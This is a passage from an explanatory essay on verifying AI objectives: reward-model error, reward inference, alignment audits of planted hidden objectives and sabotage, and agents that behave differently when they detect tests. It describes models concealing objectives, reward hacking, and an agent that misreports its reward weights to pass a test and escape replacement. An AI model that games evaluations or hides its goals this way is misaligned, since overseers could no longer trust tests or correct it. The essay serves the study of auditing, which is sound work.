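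How much harm the error does depends on how hard the agent optimises. In best-of-N sampling, the model draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score:

| N | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Researchers have seen this pattern in trained language models too. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the learned reward kept rising during training while a stronger reference reward peaked and then fell.

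Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that better selection can't remove the risk entirely. Let e² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's own responses, and let C measure how much more often a good policy gives its responses than the base model does. For any selection method, there are true rewards and a reward model with that error for which the method loses at least

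¼ · √(C · e²)

A policy that always gives one particular response out of 1,000 has C = 1,000, so an error of 0.001 can lead to a loss of at least 0.25. The paper's own method, which limits how far selection can move from the base model, achieves the best possible rate and doesn't deteriorate as N grows. C plays the same role here as K in the EPIC bound, since both grow when a policy concentrates on cases that were rare in the data used to check the reward.

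Rare errors may matter less in ordinary training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model of policy-gradient training that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable outputs have almost no effect, because the gradient scales each output's influence by its probability. How improbable the outputs must be depends on how long training lasts. With illustrative values (features of length 1 and a reward error of 1), guaranteeing an effect on the final policy below 0.1 after one unit of training time requires an initial probability under about 1 in 110,000. After two units, the same guarantee requires a probability under about 1 in 2.4 billion. Shang and colleagues also prove that some errors help. If a mediocre output is likely at the start, training can get stuck on it, and a reward that scores it too low helps the policy move past it.

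### Checking a reward model on held-out comparisons

Auditors and developers mostly evaluate reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. In the example with 1,000 responses, a random pair has a 1 in 500 chance of including the bad response, so 100 held-out comparisons have an 82% chance of leaving it out.

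Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the loss. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced noticeably different losses. Randomly flipped labels are also a fairly mild fault, since the errors aren't concentrated on one kind of response as they would be with a real bias.

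Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect accuracy can train a language model arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the reward model ranks the language model's likely responses correctly but gives them almost the same score. The same reward model may separate another language model's responses well, so an auditor can't certify it without knowing which model it will train.

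An auditor can choose better comparisons. For PPO, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the loss best on pairs of a top-ranked and a mid-ranked response, probably because strong optimisation pushes the policy towards top-ranked responses. Collecting more responses per prompt also helped, even with the same annotation budget. Drawing responses from the model before its training did not consistently help. In the 1,000-response example, the auditor needs only one comparison, between the response with the highest score and almost any other.

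The general reason for repeating such checks is that optimisation changes which responses the model produces, and good predictions on the old responses don't guarantee good behaviour on the new ones (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Shang and colleagues tried to account for this by weighting each wrong ranking in the score by how much it would harm training. Their weighted scores usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

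### Distances between learned reward models

Language-model rewards usually score a whole response at once, so the only shaping left for EPIC's first step to remove is a constant added to every response to the same prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares text reward models using a simpler measure, Kendall's τ, which is based on how often two models put a pair of responses in the same order. On one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the models disagreed in ways that partly reflected the base models they came from. Like accuracy, τ ignores how much higher one response scores than another. It also compares reward models with one another, so two that share a bias will look close even if both are wrong.

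*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied EPIC itself to reward models that combine vision and language. It reports that its fine-tuning method brought these models closer to the true reward and that agents trained on them learned faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tracked reward functions for simulated robots through repeated rounds of redesign and found no link between EPIC distance and benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other.

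That result is less damaging to EPIC than it looks. The comparison sampled moves only from competent policies, and similarly narrow coverage made Mirage look almost perfect. Many different reward functions can also produce the same good behaviour in one environment, and EPIC assigns them a large distance because they might produce different behaviour in another. But an auditor can't use the distance to predict how a particular agent will do on a particular task.

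## Inferring and checking the objectives of language models

An auditor can measure the distance between two reward functions only if a computer can evaluate both. A finished language model does not come with a reward function. Its developers may have trained it with a reward model, but an outside auditor rarely has access to that reward model, and training may have given the language model a slightly different objective.

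The exact tests are also hard to apply to text. Researchers often treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, so each run has only one step and requires no planning, but the number of possible actions is enormous. With a vocabulary of 128,000 word pieces, there are about 10¹⁰² possible responses of 20 pieces, and the matrix test needs a row for every inferior one. Shared features made most rows redundant in the six-cell grid, but nobody has a comparable list of features for text. It is also unclear whether a language model is rational in the sense the tests require, meaning that one reward function explains all its choices.

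### Do a model's choices fit one utility function?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 language models on their preferences between states of the world. Each question gives the model two outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asks which it would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

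They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome x varies from one question to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

F((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the language model picks x 76% of the time.

The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), compared with 25% when each preference is decided by coin toss. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also close to the average utility of its outcomes, as it would be for an expected-utility maximiser. A linear formula could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models. This last result is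 useful for verification because it suggests that a model's activations can serve as features in which its stated preferences are roughly linear.

The format of the questions limits what these results show. A model that cannot compare two outcomes still has to pick one, so the fit will treat it as indifferent. Models can also interpret the question in different ways. Suppose the options are "a patient in Norway recovers" and the parrot. A model might choose the parrot because patients recover every day and a parrot is more newsworthy. That choice would not show whether the model would give up the patient's recovery to get a parrot.

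In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) checked whether such preferences affect what a model does. They asked seven models to choose between policies, between saving people of different religions or nationalities, or between saving animals of different species. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models again looked coherent.

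The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. One version of the prompt promised that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked highly. The other version promised an outcome that it had ranked low. Three language models judged the entries without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways, to make sure that the quality of the writing could change at all:

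| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the first entry, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when asked to try hard and worse when winning would fund something harmful, but their own rankings made no detectable difference. The confidence interval for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is small.

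The rankings may still be meaningful despite this result. The models never had to choose between the two outcomes in the competition. They only had to decide how well to write, and developers train assistants to do good work whoever benefits. A model may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. But the exact tests assume that the same reward weights produce an agent's answers and its actions, and here the answers did not predict the actions.

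A tester may do better with questions that resemble the decisions the model will face. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from the choices. The 2026 paper found that the inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

Asking for numbers seems less promising. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models questions such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the inconsistencies were large. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent. But if a model's reports of its own rewards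 were similarly inconsistent, the test that solves k equations for k weights would give different weights depending on which k states the tester asked about.

### Inferring a reward from two sets of outputs

Another approach is to infer the objective from what the model writes. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing a model before and after training, and presents the result as a way to verify what a language model is really optimising.

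In their main experiment, they trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave the same prompts to each trained model and to the model it started from, and collected a continuation of about 20 word pieces from each. The auditor sees these pairs and tries to recover the reward function that produced the difference.

The inferred reward is linear, R(o) = w · φ(o). Here o is a continuation and φ(o) is a list of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads o, averaged over the text. These features stay fixed, and the auditor learns only the weights w. The probability that the trained model's text o⁺ beats the baseline's text o⁻ follows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for noisy comparisons:

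P(o⁺ beats o⁻) = S(α · w · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and α is a fixed constant. Each pair works like a preference query in the exact tests, except that weights that rank a pair the wrong way become less probable instead of impossible.

It may seem crude to count the trained model's text as the winner even when the baseline's happens to be less toxic. Bou and colleagues treat such cases as noise, but there is a better justification. The training rewarded low toxicity and charged a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. If training finds the best policy for that objective, the probability of each continuation is

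π_trained(o) = π_baseline(o) · exp(R(o)/β) / Z

where Z is the same for every continuation of a given prompt. Now suppose someone shows an auditor two continuations, a and b, one from each model, in random order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a came from the trained model is S((R(a) − R(b))/β), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, if a's reward is 0.6 higher and β is 0.3, the probability is S(2), or 88%.

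The method assumes that the trained model is rational in the sense that it has found the best trade-off between reward and drift. It also attributes every difference between the two models to the reward. If training made the text blander as a side effect, the inferred reward will be higher for blander text.

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities could skip the features, because the first formula implies that R(o) equals β · log(π_trained(o)/π_baseline(o)) plus a constant for each prompt. But this only restates how the model's behaviour changed, and it is hard to tell the model's objective from it. *IR³* (2026) raises a similar objection to rewards tied so closely to a model's own probabilities. It trains a separate reward network on the model's behaviour and uses interpretability tools to find which of the network's features are responsible for reward hacking, meaning scoring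 well without doing what the designers wanted.

### What Bou and colleagues found

The auditor starts with a broad normal distribution over the weights, centred on zero. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and update the distribution after each round. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is the starting point for the next round.

They tested models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They also ran the method on a second task, helpfulness, where an existing reward model took the place of the toxicity classifier. These are the results for the two Llama models:

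| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| Accuracy on single texts (F1 score) | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

Pairwise accuracy is how often the inferred reward scores the trained model's text above the baseline's. The F1 score measures how well the reward classifies single texts, for instance as toxic or not. The larger model improved the F1 score a lot on the toxicity task, but hardly at all on helpfulness.

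An accuracy of 0.75 is hard to judge. Even on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the baselines produced it only about 12% to 26% of the time, so many pairs contain two harmless texts. The true reward would also misorder some of these pairs, so an auditor would need to know its accuracy on the same data to tell how close 0.75 is to the maximum.

Bou and colleagues also report that the pairwise probabilities are well calibrated, but the Brier scores they give as evidence conflict with the reported accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result. If the reward ranks a pair wrongly, it gives the right answer a probability of at most 0.5, so the squared gap for that pair is at least 0.25. On helpfulness, the 1B model's reward ranks 27.5% of pairs wrongly, so the Brier score should be at least 0.069, but the reported score is 0.051. The accuracy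 and the Brier score therefore can't both come from the same predictions on the same pairs. The toxicity results have the same problem.

### What a shrinking posterior shows

The claim to verify objectives rests largely on the log-determinant, which for this posterior is the sum of the log variances of all the weights. It falls as the posterior gets narrower. With the 1B model on the toxicity task, it fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that their method removes the ambiguity Ng and Russell identified, that many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

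The fall looks larger than it is because the log-determinant sums over a very large number of weights. If the features are the model's full hidden state, which has 2,048 numbers in the 1B model, the typical variance fell from 0.91 to 0.65. The hidden state of the 8B model has 4,096 numbers, so its lower total of −1,285 corresponds to a typical variance of 0.73. Bou and colleagues interpret the lower total as a sign that larger models have more identifiable rewards, but by this calculation the typical weight is less certain in the larger model.

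Pairwise accuracy also did not improve, at 0.760 with one round and 0.752 with five, although the scores on single texts rose slightly. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches, so the extra certainty must come from additional data or from the method's approximations.

One of those approximations can make the posterior look much more certain than it should. The method treats the weights as independent of one another. Suppose two features, insults and swearing, always differ by the same amount within each pair. The data then reveal the sum of their weights but nothing about how that sum divides between them. Let each weight start with a variance of 1, and suppose the data fix the sum to within a variance of 0.01. This is what happens, in a simplified version where all the distributions are normal:

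| | Before the data | Exact posterior | Posterior with independent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the difference between them | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Log-determinant | 0 | −5.3 | −9.2 |

The exact calculation shows that the auditor has learned nothing more about the difference, but the approximation makes it look almost settled. An agent that penalizes only insults and one that penalizes only swearing fit the data equally well, yet they will behave differently when someone writes an insult without swearing.

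The exact log-determinant, which measures the total volume of the remaining possibilities, also falls, because the auditor did learn the sum. That volume can shrink indefinitely while one important question remains unanswered. Brown and Niekum made much the same objection to teaching algorithms that stop when the remaining volume is small.

A more basic limit, which better statistics would not remove, is that the posterior over the weights assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the auditor's chosen features. If the model's objective depends on something that those features don't capture, or that never came up in the prompts, more data will make the auditor more confident in the wrong reward function.

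Bou and colleagues do have a check for unfamiliar inputs. They compute the variance of the inferred reward for each text and find that it correlates almost perfectly (0.989) with how far the text is from the training data. But this is close to inevitable. With independent weights, the variance of the reward is

σ₁²φ₁(o)² + σ₂²φ₂(o)² + …

where σ₁² is the posterior variance of the first weight, and so on. Bou and colleagues standardise the features so that the training data average zero, which means that the sum grows as a text moves away from that average, whatever the model's objective is.

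The variance is still a useful warning. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, ranking outputs by variance placed an affected output above an unaffected one 86% to 88% of the time. Ranking by the toxicity classifier's score did so only about 55% to 58% of the time, little better than chance, and ranking by the average inferred reward did somewhat better than the classifier. A simple measure of distance from the training data would have been a tougher comparison, and it might have worked as well without inferring rewards.

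### Retraining with the inferred reward

The last stage of the method is a stronger test. Bou and colleagues trained the baseline model again, using the inferred reward instead of the toxicity classifier.

With the reward from the first round, the model exploited the reward by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words, when the prompt called for a full sentence. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier.

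This is good evidence that the later rewards capture enough of the objective to reproduce the intended behaviour on these prompts. The researchers discovered the first-round failure by retraining a model and reading its output. Pairwise accuracy would have given the auditor little warning of it, since in the separate comparison the single-round reward was slightly more accurate than the five-round one. There is also no known value of the log-determinant below which a reward is safe to use.

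In a real audit, nobody would have the original reward to compare with the inferred one. But the auditor could retrain the baseline on the inferred reward and check whether it behaves like the audited model. If the retrained model writes fragments and the audited one doesn't, the inferred reward is wrong. If they behave alike, the inferred reward may still be wrong about prompts the auditor didn't try.

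Bou and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that linear rewards over fixed features are restrictive for complex behaviour and that poor features can hide the structure of a task. They also note that a classifier served as the ground truth and that the models were small or medium-sized, so the results may not carry over to other settings. As next steps, they suggest non-linear rewards, better features and tests with several objectives at once.

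The experiments leave out the case that auditors worry about most, in which a model has an objective they don't suspect. The researchers knew what they had trained the models to do and chose prompts that would bring it out. Suppose the training had also taught the model to add chocolate to every recipe. Prompts about toxicity would rarely involve cooking, so the auditor could collect thousands of pairs, narrow the posterior and reproduce the drop in toxicity without learning about the chocolate.

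### Searching for a planted objective

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of their model Claude to have a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the team taught the model that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to do whatever reward models would score highly, even if people wouldn't want it, and then to hide this when questioned.

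Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the model's weights and samples of its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to access to the training data. This is plausible, but the four teams' results can't confirm it, because the teams with access to the data also had access to the weights. One of the more effective techniques exploited a gap in the concealment training. The model had learned to withhold the secret information when it wrote as the assistant, so the investigators had it write the user's next message instead, and it sometimes revealed all of that information.

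People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI investigator that could play it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that the investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts and often stuck to an early wrong guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and for interpreting the model's internals were key to finding the objective. Both rates may overstate the investigator's ability, since Anthropic also used the game while developing it.

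### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single planted objective is a narrow basis for judging an auditing method. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 test models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some promote themselves in summaries, others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

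An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. None of the tools let it search the training data. These are some of the results:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
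| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The investigator sees answers altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Giving the investigator the same abilities without the second model made almost no difference, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The tool meant to make models more honest hindered the investigation, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed up these false leads.

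How a behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool raised the success rate on these models by more than about 2 percentage points.

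Some behaviours are also easier to find because the model mentions them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models that answer clinical questions. Investigators with only chat access did much better with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

Unlike *The Alignment Auditor*, these audits need no baseline model, list of features or theory of how reward relates to text, and they produce a description in plain words instead of thousands of weights. But the investigator has no systematic way to cover the possibilities. AuditBench would be a good place to try reward inference, because its models are public and the person running the method wouldn't have to know the answer in advance.

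### How much a clean audit is worth

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can measure how often an auditor misses one, but not how often it flags a model that has none. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested both sabotaging and harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

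This is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample. An audit that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight, and an audit that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would clear both one time in four. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment, and a model that recognised the audit might behave well until the audit ended.

Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers on the 2025 experiment, told VentureBeat that if skilled investigators look for a hidden objective and find none, "that will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on how often they would find a hidden objective if there were one. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives, the best rate in AuditBench, then finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has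 one from 10% to 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the rate for the hardest models, the probability falls only to 8%.

The detection rate for objectives that nobody planted is unknown and may be even lower. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly legible part of it, while an objective that emerged gradually throughout training might be more widely spread and harder to find.

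## Agents that behave differently when tested

The exact tests from 2021 cannot detect an agent that behaves well only during the test, because they all rely on the assumptions that the agent answers truthfully and that it will keep acting on the reward function behind its answers.

Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational. They write that a rational agent "can answer any question related to its policy or values", and that rationality lets the tester extrapolate its behaviour to new situations. But their definition of rationality covers only the actions the agent takes in its environment, so a rational agent may still answer a tester's questions falsely.

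### What false answers do to the tests

The delivery agent with weights (−1, −7.5), which goes wrong at crossing B, fails the matrix test if it reports its weights correctly. If it reports (−1, −5) instead, both rows come out at 2 and it passes. If the tester asks for rewards, the agent can compute every answer from the false weights, so its answers will be consistent and extra questions will reveal nothing. With preference queries, it has to change only its answer about 9 dry minutes and 2 minutes with a puddle. The theorem correctly establishes that an agent with weights (−1, −5) is aligned, but the agent making the deliveries has weights (−1, −7.5).

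A rational agent may even have a reason to answer falsely. Suppose the tester replaces any agent that fails with an aligned one, which will take the short route at B. The agent under test values that route at −9.5 and the dry route at −9, so by its own reward function it gains 0.5 on every later delivery through B if it passes. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the test as outside the environment, with no consequences for the agent. If the result does have consequences, the rationality assumption implies that some of the agents the test is meant to catch will answer falsely.

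In the two-environment test, the tester watches what the agent does, so an agent that pretends to be aligned loses reward under its own reward function. The theorem assumes that each test environment runs forever, so the agent never makes up the loss. Real tests end, and an agent that expects a long deployment afterwards could accept a small loss during the test. It could also easily recognise the test, since no real city works like the two test environments.

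The agent doesn't need to plan to pass the test, either. Suppose its reward function depends on a cue z, which is 1 when something in its surroundings suggests that it is being tested and 0 otherwise. It gives a puddle a weight of −5 when z is 1 and −7.5 when z is 0. This agent is rational, and its answers are accurate for the situation in which it gives them. Like the bonus for the charging station, the cue is a feature that the tester lacks. The tester could discover the bonus by asking about more states. But if asking a question sets z to 1, the tester can't use questions to find out what the agent does when z is 0.

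### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In a preprint from February, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, stated this problem in a general form. A tester runs some fixed protocol and records histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. A hypothesis θ specifies how the agent would behave after every possible history, whether because of a reward function, a set of rules or something else. Its policy π_θ(a | h, z) gives the probability of response a after history h when the agent observes cue z. The theorem has three premises:

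1. The tester observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
2. The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on a cue correlated with testing.
3. Two hypotheses, θ and θ′, lead to the same behaviour on the observed histories and different behaviour on others.

Santos-Grueiro proves that no test using this protocol can tell θ from θ′. The probability of a history is the probability of the tester's inputs times the probability of the agent's responses, averaged over the cues that occur during testing. The tester's inputs follow the same rule under both hypotheses, and by the third premise so do the responses. Every history therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, so any rule for passing or failing agents will pass them equally often under either one.

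Repeating the protocol doesn't help detect an agent that errs only outside the test, because it passes as often as an aligned agent however long the test runs. Asking more questions does make an agent that errs at random, as in the impossibility result for sampled actions, less likely to pass.

Passing a test narrows the hypotheses about an agent to those that predict the same behavior under the test protocol, but it doesn't identify which of them is true. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*.

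This doesn't always matter, because a tester can pass an agent without knowing its exact objective. Santos-Grueiro counts a hypothesis as verifiable only if no other hypothesis would produce the same observations. The exact tests never meet that standard, since the weights (−1, −5) and (−2, −10) give the same answers to every preference question. They still work because every reward function in the polytope is aligned. The tester has a problem only if the hypotheses that would produce the same observations include an agent that misbehaves after the test.

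Brown and colleagues assume that the agent and the tester share features. This excludes agents that behave differently when tested, because an agent can't then agree with the tester on the test and be misaligned elsewhere. Their 2021 theorems are consistent with Santos-Grueiro's because the two start from different assumptions about which agents are possible.

### Does the third premise assume the conclusion?

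One objection is that the theorem proves very little. The third premise is that two hypotheses agree on everything the tester observes, and the conclusion is that the tester can't tell them apart. The proof doesn't need the second premise. An agent that ignores all cues and goes wrong at a crossing nobody asked about satisfies the other two premises, so the argument also applies to a test that leaves something out.

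Santos-Grueiro replies that the theorem is conditional and "not intended as a universal impossibility result". That answers the charge of overclaiming but leaves open whether real agents satisfy the premises. Every test satisfies the first premise. The second explains why the third is hard to rule out. A tester can deal with an untested crossing by adding a question about it, but if the agent responds to signs of testing, the new question will carry the same signs as the old ones.

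Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to follow one policy when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. This shows that such agents can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Other work suggests that ordinary training can at least produce reasoning about tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) for the finding that such reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities.

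### How far tested and deployed behaviour can differ

An agent can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can recognise them. Santos-Grueiro expresses this as a bound. Let 𝐑 be the setting (test or deployment, with equal probability), Z everything the agent observes, and A what it does.

The mutual information I(Z; 𝐑) measures how much Z reveals about the setting. It is 0 if the agent can't tell at all and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if it can always tell. (A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but based on natural logarithms.) The agent learns about the setting only through Z, so its actions can't reveal more about the setting than Z does:

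I(A; 𝐑) ≤ I(Z; 𝐑)

Let V be the total variation distance between the agent's behaviour in tests and in deployment, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. For two equally likely settings, V²/2 is at most I(A; 𝐑), so

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; 𝐑))

With 0.02 nats, V is at most √0.04 = 0.2, so an agent that misbehaves in 1% of tests misbehaves in at most 21% of deployed cases.

Suppose a cue lets the agent guess correctly 60% of the time, in both settings, whether it is being tested or deployed. Such a cue carries about 0.02 nats. An agent that misbehaved whenever the cue pointed to deployment would misbehave in 40% of tests and 60% of deployed cases. The difference is 0.2, so the bound is almost exact here.

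Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated 10-by-10 grid in which an agent has to get past lava to a goal. The tests use 1,000 layouts, and in all of them blue guardrails surround a bridge. In deployment, the guardrails are present only half the time, but the lava is just as deadly. One agent avoids the lava either way. Another also tries to save steps. It follows the safe path if the density of guardrails is above 0.9 and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava. Santos-Grueiro ran 100,000 episodes for each agent in each setting:

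| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

One agent fails 9 times in the tests and the other fails 8 times, but the second fails almost half the time in deployment. By the formula for mutual information, guardrails that are always present in tests and present half the time in deployment carry about 0.22 nats of information about whether the agent is being tested. The bound then allows the failure rates in tests and deployment to differ by up to 0.66, and they actually differ by 0.48.

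A third agent in the example uses the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. It too can do well in the tests and badly afterwards, although it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. The tester can't tell from behaviour in the tests which of these agents they have.

The tester can easily fix this by removing the guardrails from half the layouts. The guardrails then carry no information about the setting, and the agent that takes the shortcut will fail about 48% of its tests. But the tester has to know that guardrails matter, or copy the deployed layouts closely enough to get the guardrails right by accident.

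The bound gives testers a reason to make tests resemble deployment, even if they don't know what the agent is trying to do. But a strong guarantee requires a very close resemblance. Suppose an agent never misbehaves in tests and the tester wants to be sure that it will misbehave in fewer than one in 1,000 deployed cases. The bound guarantees this only if the information is below 0.0000005 nats, which corresponds to a cue that is right 50.05% of the time. Small amounts of information can also add up over a long task. If each of 25 messages contributes 0.02 nats, the total is 0.5 and the bound on V is 1, which rules nothing out.

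It is hard to set an upper limit on how much information the test cases give the agent about whether it is being tested, but the tester needs one. Even if one classifier can't distinguish the tests from real use, a better classifier or the agent might. The tester can be certain that the test cases give no such information only by drawing them from deployment and adding nothing the agent could notice. That means watching the agent do its real work, where its mistakes have real effects and dangerous situations may be rare.

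Developers are trying to make tests more like deployment. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's use of test scenarios that start from real internal transcripts. OpenAI has built simulations from anonymised real conversations. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company warns that a model may detect inconsistencies in simulated tool replies, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

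### How often current models recognise tests

In September 2026, Li and colleagues, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, published measurements of how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read transcripts and answered up to five closed questions about where they came from. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

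A model that scores 0.89 must have some cut-off at which it flags at least 53 percentage points more of the test transcripts than of the real ones. An agent that acted on that judgment could therefore behave differently in at least 53% of cases, assuming it could judge as well in the middle of a task as when reading a finished transcript.

Some of these scores may reflect the choice of transcripts. The tests in the collection were mostly short questions and answers, while real use included more long coding sessions, so a model could do well partly by recognising the kind of task. Li and colleagues found another distortion, which they partly correct for: among the real transcripts, which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every model that judged the transcripts rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most realistic.

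They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. An agent that can do this may never consider the question during a task, or may consider it and behave the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a paper by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' stated awareness of a test had limited effect on their behaviour.

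On 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) reported results for six models on tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compares a safety test with similar situations in real use. According to Infobae, the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

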